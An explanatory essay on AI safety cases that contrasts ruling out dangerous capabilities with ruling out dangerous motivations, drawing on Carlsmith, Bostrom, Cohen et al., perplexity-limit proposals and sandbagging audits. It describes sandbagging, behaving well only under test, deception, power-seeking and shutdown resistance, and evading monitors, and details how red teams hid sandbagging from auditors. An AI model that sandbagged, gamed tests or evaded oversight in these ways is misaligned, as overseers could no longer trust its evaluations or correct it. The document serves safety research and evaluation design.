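# Excluding dangerous AI capabilities versus excluding dangerous AI motivations

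## What it means to show that something is absent from an AI system

Before releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system, developers have to argue that it is safe enough to use. One way is to point to a dangerous ability or motivation that the system lacks. A *capability exclusion* is a claim that a system cannot do a named dangerous thing, such as break into a computer network or carry out a plan over several months. A *motivation exclusion* is a claim that a system lacks a named dangerous goal or tendency, such as a goal of gaining power over people, regardless of what it can do.

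Either claim can be part of a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use matters because the same model may be harmless as a translation tool but dangerous with access to a bank's servers.

### Why developers argue from absence

No one has a dependable way to show that a system produced by machine learning has good goals, although it would be simpler to show that and stop there. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives several reasons for the difficulty.

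Training selects for behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to seek the exit or to seek the green arrow, and either goal earns a perfect score. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else, and the developers may never have built one. Checking the scoring rule would not reveal the fault, because the rule is correct.

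Trained systems are also hard to interpret. Developers choose the architecture, size and training process, but the result is in many respects a black box, and they must run experiments to learn what it knows and how it is liable to behave. A claim of absence can also cover far more inputs than anyone can test. Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" if problems with its objectives never cause unintended behaviour on any input that the physical world could supply, and testers can try only a small sample of those. "Practical" alignment is a weaker standard that covers only the inputs the system will receive, but somebody has to predict or restrict those inputs.

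Showing that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability or motivation requires less than showing that it shares human values. For example, a tester can check whether a system can copy itself to another machine by giving it that task. Showing absence may also be enough for safety. Carlsmith points out that a house-cleaning robot or an automated financial manager doesn't need to share its owner's views on politics or romantic partners. It only has to refrain from certain things, and a system that shuts itself down in unfamiliar situations could do that without fully sharing human values.

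Having to rule out only one specific thing helps more with abilities than with motives. Someone trying to show that a system has no goal of gaining power has to work with the same opaque network and ambiguous training record as someone trying to show that its goals are good. The first task is narrower because it concerns only one goal, but goals are still hard to infer from behaviour.

### Capability and propensity

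*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries and has good tools, prompts and training. *Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it has several options. A locksmith who has the skill and equipment to enter most of the houses on a street, but robs none of them, has a high capability for burglary and a low propensity for it. A neighbour who would gladly rob the whole street but cannot open a lock has a low capability and a high propensity.

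Suppose a coding assistant is asked to fix a program that fails its tests, and a file in the same folder contains an administrator's password that would let it switch the tests off. A tester can measure the assistant's capability to switch them off by telling it to try. That instruction would spoil a test of propensity, which measures whether the assistant would switch the tests off unasked when it could also fix the program honestly.

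Failures can also be divided into those of competence and those of motive. In Carlsmith's example, a system trying to make money on the stock market loses some because it misjudged a share price. The designers did not intend the loss, but it came from a lack of competence. In a failure of motive, the system competently does something its designers did not intend. The difference is like that between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. Carlsmith concedes that there is no rigorous method for sorting every failure into one group or the other.

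Capability means what a system can do at its best, so testers need to draw out its best performance. This is called *elicitation*, and it may involve careful prompting, extra tools or further training. A poor score after little elicitation is weak evidence of inability, and weaker still if the system is *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming on the test). Tests of propensity have a related weakness. A system with *evaluation awareness*, meaning it recognises that it is, or may be, under test, may behave well there and differently elsewhere.

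An experiment with simulated organisms, which Carlsmith takes from an account by Luke Muehlhauser, shows a very simple forerunner of both problems. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast the organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, the program measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The population evolved to stop copying inside the test environment and keep copying outside it. Ofria then randomised the test inputs to make the environment harder to detect. The organisms next evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test. Deleting the fast copiers that the test caught was enough to favour those it missed, and the organisms probably neither understood the test nor wished to deceive.

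### Bostrom's two kinds of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished limiting an AI's abilities from shaping its motives in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more intelligent than people. Bostrom asks how a project could keep such a system from harming the project's interests, which he calls the control problem. Watching the system behave well during development does not solve this problem, because a system that can plan strategically may cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group guide to the book, summarises the two remaining kinds of method as capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its motives.

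Bostrom's category of capability control is broader than capability exclusion. It includes "boxing", which restricts the system's contact with the outside world, incentive schemes that reward cooperation, and "tripwires", which shut the system down if it crosses some boundary. Only "stunting" removes an ability from the system itself; a boxed system may be just as capable as before but have fewer opportunities to act. Carlsmith's scheme draws this distinction more clearly because it puts a system's options and incentives under a separate heading, "circumstances". Outside controls such as monitoring and containment are likewise a third factor in calculating risk, alongside capability and propensity.

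Developers who stunt a system must weaken it enough to make it safe but leave it capable enough to be worth using. Withholding information may not achieve this, because a strong system can infer a great deal from limited information.

Motivation selection is likewise broader than motivation exclusion. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) describes the aim of motivation selection as motives that are benevolent or merely non-threatening, while a motivation exclusion claims only that the motives are non-threatening. The closest of Bostrom's methods to exclusion is "domesticity", which gives the system goals that confine it to acting on a small scale and in a narrow setting. The post compares this to breeding and training animals that lack the drive to harm their owners. The difficulty is that the system's idea of a small, contained effect has to match the human one. Capability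 control does not require this match, since its protection is supposed to hold whatever the system's motives are.

According to *Superintelligence 20*, the same reading group's guide to a later chapter, Bostrom nevertheless regards capability control as a short-term measure and thinks people will at some point want to select the motivations of AIs. *Superintelligence 13* explains that a project that limits its own system does not limit other projects, so a less careful developer's unconstrained system may overtake it. On this view, capability control is like slowing AI research, in that it gives people time to find a better solution. The guide adds that this may be too gloomy, since a limited system could be almost as useful as an unlimited one, or could at least help people reach a more stable situation. Carlsmith similarly argues that there are strong incentives to make the leading systems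 more capable, so a safety strategy that depends on keeping their capabilities low risks becoming obsolete unless it leads to one that scales.

A more hopeful proposal treats the limit as a lasting design target. *Bounded AI might be viable* describes a space with one dimension for each capability. Some combinations of capabilities risk catastrophe from a system that pursues its aims without bound and cannot be interrupted. Other combinations are enough to deliver a large part of the benefits of superintelligence. Developers could stay in a "Goldilocks Zone" between these two thresholds. The disagreement with Bostrom is about whether this zone contains any combinations at all. It is empty if the abilities that make AI valuable are the same ones that make it dangerous.

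### Carlsmith's three ingredients

Carlsmith considers one kind of harm, in which AI systems seek power in ways their designers did not intend, because their objectives are flawed, and humanity permanently loses power. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent. The report describes the dangerous systems by three properties.

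A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It need not match people at every task.

*Agentic planning* means that a system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, meets this condition, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request meets it only if it writes the plan as a means to an objective it is pursuing.

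A system has *strategic awareness* if the models it uses in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the world. Such a system could work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent its own shutdown. AlphaGo fails this condition because its models represent only the game of Go. A later restatement of the argument, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), also lists a narrower condition, *situational awareness*, which it describes as a system's awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in deployment. A system could know that it is being tested without having a developed understanding of what it would gain from power.

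Advanced capability and strategic awareness are both abilities, if knowledge counts as an ability. Agentic planning involves both ability and motivation. Carlsmith classes preventing planning and strategic awareness as ways of controlling capabilities, and the skill of making plans is a capability. But the definition of agentic planning also includes the words "in pursuit of objectives", so a planning system must have some motive. That motive need not be bad, long-term or stable. Carlsmith counts some self-driving cars as agentic planners, for example.

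A system could therefore have all three properties and be harmless. The argument covers dangerous motives in a separate premise, that systems with these properties will be hard to build without objectives that lead to unintended power-seeking. The link between a faulty objective and power-seeking is a hypothesis called *instrumental convergence*, which holds that power helps with almost any aim, so a capable planner with a faulty aim will tend to have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that manages an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends electricity only to town A. The harm as described is limited, but a strategically aware version might go on to take over extra computers for its calculations, or resist engineers' attempts to remove it from the grid, even though gaining power is not part of its goal.

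Instrumental convergence is a problem for anyone who defines a motivation exclusion as a list of forbidden goals, because a goal that looks ordinary can still give a system a reason to act dangerously. But Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that may be false. Training might instil habits of thought that steer a system away from plans involving power, even if its objectives are faulty. Carlsmith thinks this would be delicate to achieve, since the system would have to keep passing over an option it was well placed to notice.

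### The argument that both exclusions share

A capability exclusion and a motivation exclusion rest on the same short argument, where X stands for the missing ability or the missing motive.

1. Harm of this kind needs X.
2. The system lacks X.
3. Therefore the system will not cause harm of this kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so doubting it means doubting one of them. X may be present after all, or the harm may not require X. Suppose a householder feels safe from a neighbour because burglary requires picking locks and the neighbour can't pick them. The householder could be wrong because the neighbour has secretly learned how, or because the neighbour can get in through a window.

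Tests of the system bear mainly on premise 2. They can go wrong because of poor elicitation, sandbagging, or testers examining the wrong unit. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks them into tasks. No single program pursues the company's earnings, but together they form a strategically aware system that plans in pursuit of them. A tester who examined each program alone would correctly report that none of them did agentic planning, but would miss that the whole system does.

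Premise 1 needs a different kind of support, an account of how the harm comes about and why it can't happen without X. Carlsmith's three properties go some way towards this because he chose them to be closer to necessary for danger than sufficient for it, though he doubts that any capability threshold is both. But they concern only one route to catastrophe, and a system without strategic awareness, one of the three, could still help a criminal write malicious software.

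People also tend to reason that if humans use some ability to do a task, a machine will need that ability too. Carlsmith considers the track record of such reasoning quite poor. The self-driving cars of 2021 managed with little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. Similarly, one might have expected the strategy game StarCraft to require high-level planning, yet it was unclear whether AlphaStar, a program that played it well, did any. A safety case that rests on the assumption that a system cannot cause some harm because it cannot plan could be wrong in the same way, since the harm may not require planning.

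The same premise can fail for motives, because a system can do harm without any wicked goal. A locksmith who opens a door for a customer, and later learns that the customer did not own the house, has helped in a burglary while wanting only to do the job. An AI system that obeys a malicious user is in a similar position. Ambition may also be unnecessary. Carlsmith argues that agents need not be unusually greedy to seek power. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort so rarely succeeds, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The claim that serious power-seeking needs ambitious goals may therefore be true of a system that would struggle to gain power, but false of a more capable system with the same modest goals.

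## Choosing what to exclude and stating it so that it can be tested

Nobody can check either premise of an exclusion until its author has said exactly which capability or motivation is being excluded. If a developer claims only that a system "lacks long-horizon planning" and the system then finishes a three-day project, the developer can reply that long-horizon planning means something longer. A developer can likewise defend the claim that a system "lacks ambitious goals" by calling almost any troubling act a mistake. To make a claim testable, its author has to say in advance which result would refute it.

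### Writing the claim

The claim has to name the system it covers, because the same model can do more when combined with other software or agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), a position paper from IBM Research, describes several ways to extend a model. An outside program can split a large task into parts for the model to solve, one run can use results stored from another, and several agents can coordinate. A model that loses track of a month-long plan in a single session may therefore be part of a system that can carry out the plan.

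The claim also needs a threshold, and the number of copies affects how high the threshold should be. If a system succeeds in only 5 per cent of its attempts and someone runs it fifty times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so the real chance would be lower, though still well above 5 per cent.

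A claim also needs to state the test conditions (how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, and what help the system had) and the period it covers. It needs an end date because developers retrain models and add tools, and AI systems can finish longer and longer tasks.

The table rewrites both vague claims for an imaginary model M. The figures are only illustrations.

| | "Lacks long-horizon planning" | "Lacks ambitious goals" |
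|---|---|---|
| System | M with a code editor, web access, notes that last between sessions, and up to 50 copies working together | The same |
| Threshold | Completes fewer than 10 per cent of software projects that would take a skilled person two weeks or more | Takes money, access or influence that its task does not need in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs |
| Conditions | Testers have spent 500 hours improving its prompts, tools and training, and nobody helps it during an attempt | It has a real-looking opportunity, no instruction to take or leave it, and shows no sign of recognising a test |
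| Period | Three months, or until developers retrain M or add tools | The same |

Someone could now refute either claim. If M failed at all of 30 suitable projects, a true success rate of 10 per cent or more would be unlikely, since a system with that rate would fail 30 times in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. Several successes would refute the claim. The developer would also have to justify the two-week threshold with an account of the harm. If the attack that worries the developer would take a skilled person two months, a two-week threshold leaves some margin.

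The claim about goals is still vaguer than the claim about planning, even with as many numbers in it. Finishing long projects is close to what people mean by long-horizon planning, so the rewritten claim about planning keeps most of its original meaning. The rewritten claim about goals describes acts rather than goals, so a system with an ambitious goal would satisfy it if the system judged every test opportunity too small or too risky.

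Ambition also has no agreed unit. Testers can rank projects by the hours a skilled person would need, but they have no similar scale for comparing a wish to win every chess tournament for a century with a wish to control one small town for a week. The meaning of "that its task does not need" also depends on the task. An assistant fixing a spreadsheet doesn't need a bank account, but one running a shop for a client for a year would struggle without one.

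A single result is also harder to interpret when testing for motivations. If M completes a two-week software project unaided, that shows it can, whatever was going on inside it. If M copies an administrator's password, it may have a lasting interest in access, or it may have misread its instructions or thought the password was part of the job. Testers can also draw up a fairly representative set of two-week software projects, but they can't list every situation that might bring out an unwanted goal. Three thousand runs without the unwanted behavior would make a true rate of 1 in 1,000 unlikely only for situations like the ones they tested.

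### The case for excluding long-term planning

These difficulties with motives are one reason to exclude an ability instead. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue for this approach to long-term planning agents, which are systems that plan over long periods in pursuit of a goal.

The argument begins with reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that rewards a system for the behaviour its developers want. Suppose a system makes plans to collect as much reward as it can over a long period. The people in charge can withhold the reward, correct the system or switch it off, so a plan that removes their control may collect more reward than one that keeps it. A sufficiently capable agent would therefore remove their control if it had the opportunity.

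Cohen and colleagues then extend the argument from RL agents to all long-term planning agents. Because of instrumental convergence, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to remove human control, and one that plans far enough ahead has time to benefit from doing so. Such an agent also has a reason to deceive people, so its good behaviour during testing is weak evidence that it is safe, as Bostrom warned.

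Osogami, drawing partly on the same article, describes a dilemma for testers. Giving the agent a real chance to seize control could cause irreversible harm, while a fake chance is safer but could produce a misleading result if the agent realizes it is being tested. The agent might also behave harmlessly until a fixed date, by which time it would be in use.

If a dangerous agent can hide its tendencies, passing a test may be only weak evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent has dangerous tendencies. A safe agent would pass their test 99 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one would pass 95 per cent of the time by hiding its tendencies. After a pass, the chance that the agent is dangerous is still about 19 per cent.

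Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Under this proposal, a regulator has to recognise a prohibited system before anyone builds it, whereas the capability exclusions described so far involve examining a finished system and finding that it can't plan.

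The word "sufficiently" limits this argument to agents that can recognise a test and keep up a deception. A weaker agent can still reveal its tendencies to testers, so the argument gives no reason to ban it. The argument also assumes that the incentive will shape what the agent does. If training instilled the power-avoiding habits of thought that Carlsmith considers possible, the ban would cover some harmless agents. Cohen and colleagues could reply that nobody could identify the harmless ones by watching them in tests. The disagreement therefore depends on whether other evidence, such as an examination of a system's internal workings, could identify them.

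### Defining the agents to be excluded

A regulator who accepted this argument would still have to say which agents it covers. According to Osogami, Cohen and colleagues would count a system as dangerously capable if developers train it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. They don't say how much is enough, and the only specific measure they suggest is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

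Training compute has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and below the 10²⁶ that some researchers have recommended as a threshold.

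A compute figure indicates how large a training run was, but large models differ in what they can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that some training methods add more capability than others for the same amount of compute. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, probably adds more per operation than earlier stages do. Osogami points out that much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from computing done during inference, when people use the finished model, and a limit on training compute doesn't cover this.

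Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raised the same problem for laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China. Caputo observed that lawmakers were relying on the assumption that the path to more advanced AI was to scale up pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At the time there was growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining has since begun to improve again. This makes the regulator's problem harder, because capability now grows through both pretraining and the later stages.

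Osogami thinks counting the compute used at inference would not fix this. Researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference compute than with training compute. Several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of each other, which raises the odds that one run finds a dangerous loophole. It is also unclear where one run ends, since a later run may reuse stored results. And if an agent keeps learning while it works, inference is hard to separate from training.

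Osogami proposes limiting how far an agent may operate autonomously, however its developers built it. He measures autonomy by the length and content of the agent's sequence of actions. In the simplest version, if experience has shown that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk, a sequence of T actions should have low risk too, so the agent may take T actions in a row. T can rise as experience accumulates. Osogami reasons that people can recognise and exclude harmful single actions during development, and that a few actions together are not much worse, but that nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of optimised actions are safe.

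This has a practical advantage over older proposals for "low-impact" AI, which are based on the state an agent leaves its surroundings in, because an agent's actions are easy to record, while no one can observe the state of the whole internet.

In its simplest form, a limit on actions counts very different actions equally. Osogami's definition of an action includes anything from uttering a word to making a physical movement, so a thousand words of a memo would count the same as a thousand bank transfers. Some single actions are harmful only in certain circumstances, as when a routine command to delete old files erases the only copy of a hospital's records. The rule also has to define what resets the count, because an agent that can leave itself notes can continue a long plan across many short runs.

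The step from T − 1 to T also relies on the kind of evidence that Cohen and colleagues distrust. An agent that was waiting for a longer run would behave well at every shorter length, and its good record would then be used to justify the longer run. The limit might still interrupt a plan that needed more than T steps, but stopping an agent after a hundred actions does not remove its ability to plan a thousand. Osogami's rule therefore restricts the agent's circumstances, and a safety case that relies on it should say so. The idea is still useful for writing a capability exclusion, because testers can count how many steps a system can complete without help.

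### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, leaders of the AI company OpenAI proposed limiting AI by another measure, based on what pretraining has produced rather than how much computing it used. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. A measure of how well a model predicts should therefore track overall progress.

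That measure is perplexity. At each point in a text it has not seen, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The model's loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

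Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to promise not to cross common limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. These figures must be logarithms, since perplexity can't be lower than 1, and Mowshowitz describes the measure as log-perplexity.

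A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put the proposal in terms of human ability and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

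Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to a proposed AI speed limit, gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal score for general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes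 much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss, to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model assigns every Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, one Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, although the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover expect subtler ones, and think it may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming.

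Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of producing unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (tasks with automatic scoring) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to restrict AI systems' capabilities might therefore make their motives worse.

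In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52 per cent as fast as the capability of the best such models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a cap meant that companies could improve their models only at a fixed perplexity.

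Perplexity can mislead even as a measure of prediction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because perplexity also rewards confidence. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it always favors the right answer, and its perplexity is about 1.67. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.4 on the tenth. It gets one question in ten wrong, but its perplexity is only about 1.11.

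Larsen and colleagues still think that a limit on perplexity would do some good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow progress and could give companies a first standard to improve on. They note that Pachocki had already acknowledged several problems, including that laboratories are difficult to compare and that the limit neglects advances outside pretraining. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity much better than compute for setting the pace. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a count of operations would not measure.

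These arguments are about slowing AI development, but a capability exclusion has to name something dangerous that a system cannot do. No one has worked out which abilities emerge at which level of perplexity, and models with the same perplexity can have quite different abilities, as GPT-4o and o1 show. "This model's log-perplexity is above 0.8" is precise and easy to refute, but it does not imply that the model can't break into a network. The measures Kaplan would add come closer to naming a dangerous ability. They include a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer could set a threshold for evading monitoring and explain which harms require that ability.

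### Telling abilities from tendencies

Choosing between the two kinds of exclusion requires being able to tell whether an item is a capability or a motivation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides an existing way to sort them. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists model capabilities and model propensities separately as possible sources of large-scale risk, with another list for circumstances such as access to tools and the number of users.

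The capabilities include carrying out cyberattacks, helping with biological or chemical weapons, operating autonomously, planning over long horizons and evading human oversight. The propensities include misalignment with human intentions, power-seeking, discriminatory bias and making things up. Deception appears under both, as an ability and as a tendency to use it. This is sensible because a developer could claim that either is absent, and each claim would need different evidence.

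In harder cases, testers can check whether a strong incentive is enough to bring out the behaviour, giving the system a reason to act without teaching it how. The honest locksmith from the previous section will open the door for a large sum, but no amount of money will enable the neighbour who can't pick locks to do so. If the incentive brings out the behaviour, the system already has the ability and only a motivation exclusion is possible. Otherwise, the ability is probably missing.

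Testers can give an AI system an incentive to succeed at a task by telling it to try as hard as it can or by giving it a score that depends on success. Success is stronger evidence that the system has the ability than failure is that it lacks it, because a system that is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) may ignore the incentive. Success is harder to interpret after further training on rewards, since that training can teach the ability as well as give the system a reason to use it.

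For failures, the question is instead whether a strong incentive would make them stop. For example, a model might invent a court case when a lawyer asks for a precedent. An incentive to be accurate might lead it to admit that it knows of none, so the invention is partly a tendency. But no incentive would supply a precedent the model never learned, so the failure is also partly an inability. The Code lists making things up and unreliable performance as propensities, but a safety claim about either should separate the tendency from the inability.

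Recognising a test is another item that involves both an ability and a tendency. The Code treats a model's capacity to reason about itself and its situation as a capability. But a model may correctly identify a test when asked and otherwise never consider whether it is being tested. A developer who claims that a model "is not aware of being tested" needs to say whether it lacks the ability to recognise a test or the tendency to wonder if it is in one.

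Short-sightedness is more important because it directly affects whether a system belongs to the class Cohen and colleagues would forbid. A system may be short-sighted because it can't predict what its actions will lead to next month, or because it can predict those outcomes well but gives them little weight.

Suppose a system can collect 10 points today or 100 points in thirty days, and it takes the 10. One explanation is that it can't plan more than five days ahead, so it hasn't found the route to the 100. Another is that it values each point 10 per cent less for every day of delay. The 100 points would then be worth 100 × 0.9³⁰, or about 4 points today, so taking the 10 makes sense.

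The two systems behave identically until the delayed prize becomes large enough. If it is 1,000 points, the system that discounts the future values it at about 42 points today, so it will now make a thirty-day plan and wait. The system that can't see past five days will still take the 10. A developer who describes both as "short-sighted" is excluding a motivation in the first and a capability in the second. For the system that discounts, the claim must specify how much the system could gain by waiting, because a large enough prize would bring out the long-term planning that the claim is supposed to rule out.

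## Testing that a system lacks a dangerous capability

Once a developer has stated exactly what a system is supposed to be unable to do, testers try to make the system do it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that most tests of dangerous capabilities follow, although testers often leave some steps unstated. Testers map the abilities that the harm requires, choose tasks that measure each one, draw out the system's best performance, run the tasks, and combine the results to estimate whether the system could cause the harm. The paper is about *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, but the procedure can be used to test for any dangerous capability.

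### From a harm to a set of tasks

To steal a bank's customer records, an AI agent would have to find a weakness in the bank's network, write code to exploit it, move from the first computer it reached to the one that holds the records, and copy them without setting off an alarm. Balesni and colleagues represent the abilities needed for this kind of task as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of boxes and arrows with no loops. Each box is an ability, and each arrow shows that one ability depends on another or contributes to it.

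The map has to include every ability that could lead to the harm, and this one doesn't. An agent could also phone an employee and talk them into giving up a password, and then it might not need to write any code. There is no agreed way to show that a map is complete. Developers can consult experts from different fields and update the map as researchers find new routes, but the tests won't reveal a gap, because every test measures something already on the map. Developers learn of a gap when a critic describes a route that bypasses the mapped abilities, or when a criminal uses one.

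Testers then need tasks for every ability on the map. If they lack tasks for some abilities, they need good evidence that a system that does badly on the existing tasks would also do badly on the missing ones. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how developers might choose tasks to test a system's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They would start with several risk models, or accounts of how an attack could do harm, and derive proxy tasks from each. They would then define the settings in which to run the tasks and connect the results to the main claim through a series of more specific claims.

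Testers can't safely try some tasks, such as robbing a real bank, so they use a proxy task instead. A proxy is realistic enough if a system's performance on it predicts the system's performance in use. Realistic proxies are hard to build for abilities that involve other people, large computer systems or long periods, and some abilities may appear only when millions of people are using the system.

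When testing is meant to show that a system lacks a capability, making the task too hard is a worse error than making it too easy. A test network with an obvious flaw and no security staff is easier to break into than a bank's network, so failure there is strong evidence of inability. Failure is much weaker evidence if testers give the system only a plain command line when a real attacker would supply specialised tools. One sign of this problem is that users get the system to do work that its test scores implied it couldn't do.

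### Drawing out the best performance

A low score is evidence that a system lacks a capability only if testers have brought the system close to its best possible performance or know roughly how much better it could do. Balesni and colleagues recommend using the best available scaffolding (software that gives the model things like tools and memory), repeatedly finding and addressing the system's mistakes, and fine-tuning it (training it further) on correct examples. This takes time and money, and the techniques improve quickly. If scores are still rising when the testers stop, or if an outsider doubles the score with a new prompt, the testers' attempts to elicit the capability were too weak.

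Better prompts and tools help a system that is trying, but may do nothing for one that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because testers may not know the system's true capability. The researchers avoid this problem by using harmless tasks. They train the language model Kimi K2.6 on synthetic documents to make it believe that these tasks are a stand-in for a test of dangerous abilities. They also give it a reason to do badly by telling it that its developers will modify any version that scores too high. The model then does the tasks with and without a note presenting them as a dangerous-capability test. A lower score with the note would be evidence of sandbagging, because the score without it shows what the model can do. This method can reveal a readiness to sandbag, but testers have no such baseline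 for tasks that really are dangerous.

Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a system is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Testers can show that it is incapable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires. They can also monitor it for signs that it intends to underperform, which works as long as the system has to write down its reasoning and can't disguise it. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that monitoring would be impossible for a system that could plan entirely within its internal calculations. Finally, testers can try to prevent sandbagging, mainly by fine-tuning the system.

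### Finding sandbaggers and removing sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) compared detection with fine-tuning in a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five language models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were not trained to underperform, but the red team could add odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

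The blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, varied the prompts and used probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly and accused all three honest ones. One of those was a copy of a small, trusted model that the red team had padded to look larger, so the blue team expected more of it and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. Cedar's transcripts showed no sign of sandbagging because the red team had trained it to imitate the answers of a real weaker model. The probes flagged Cedar, but the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

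The blue team then had another 80 hours and could now train the models. For each test it could cover, the team trained each model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with the password, and the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercise where Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers tried it after the contest, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

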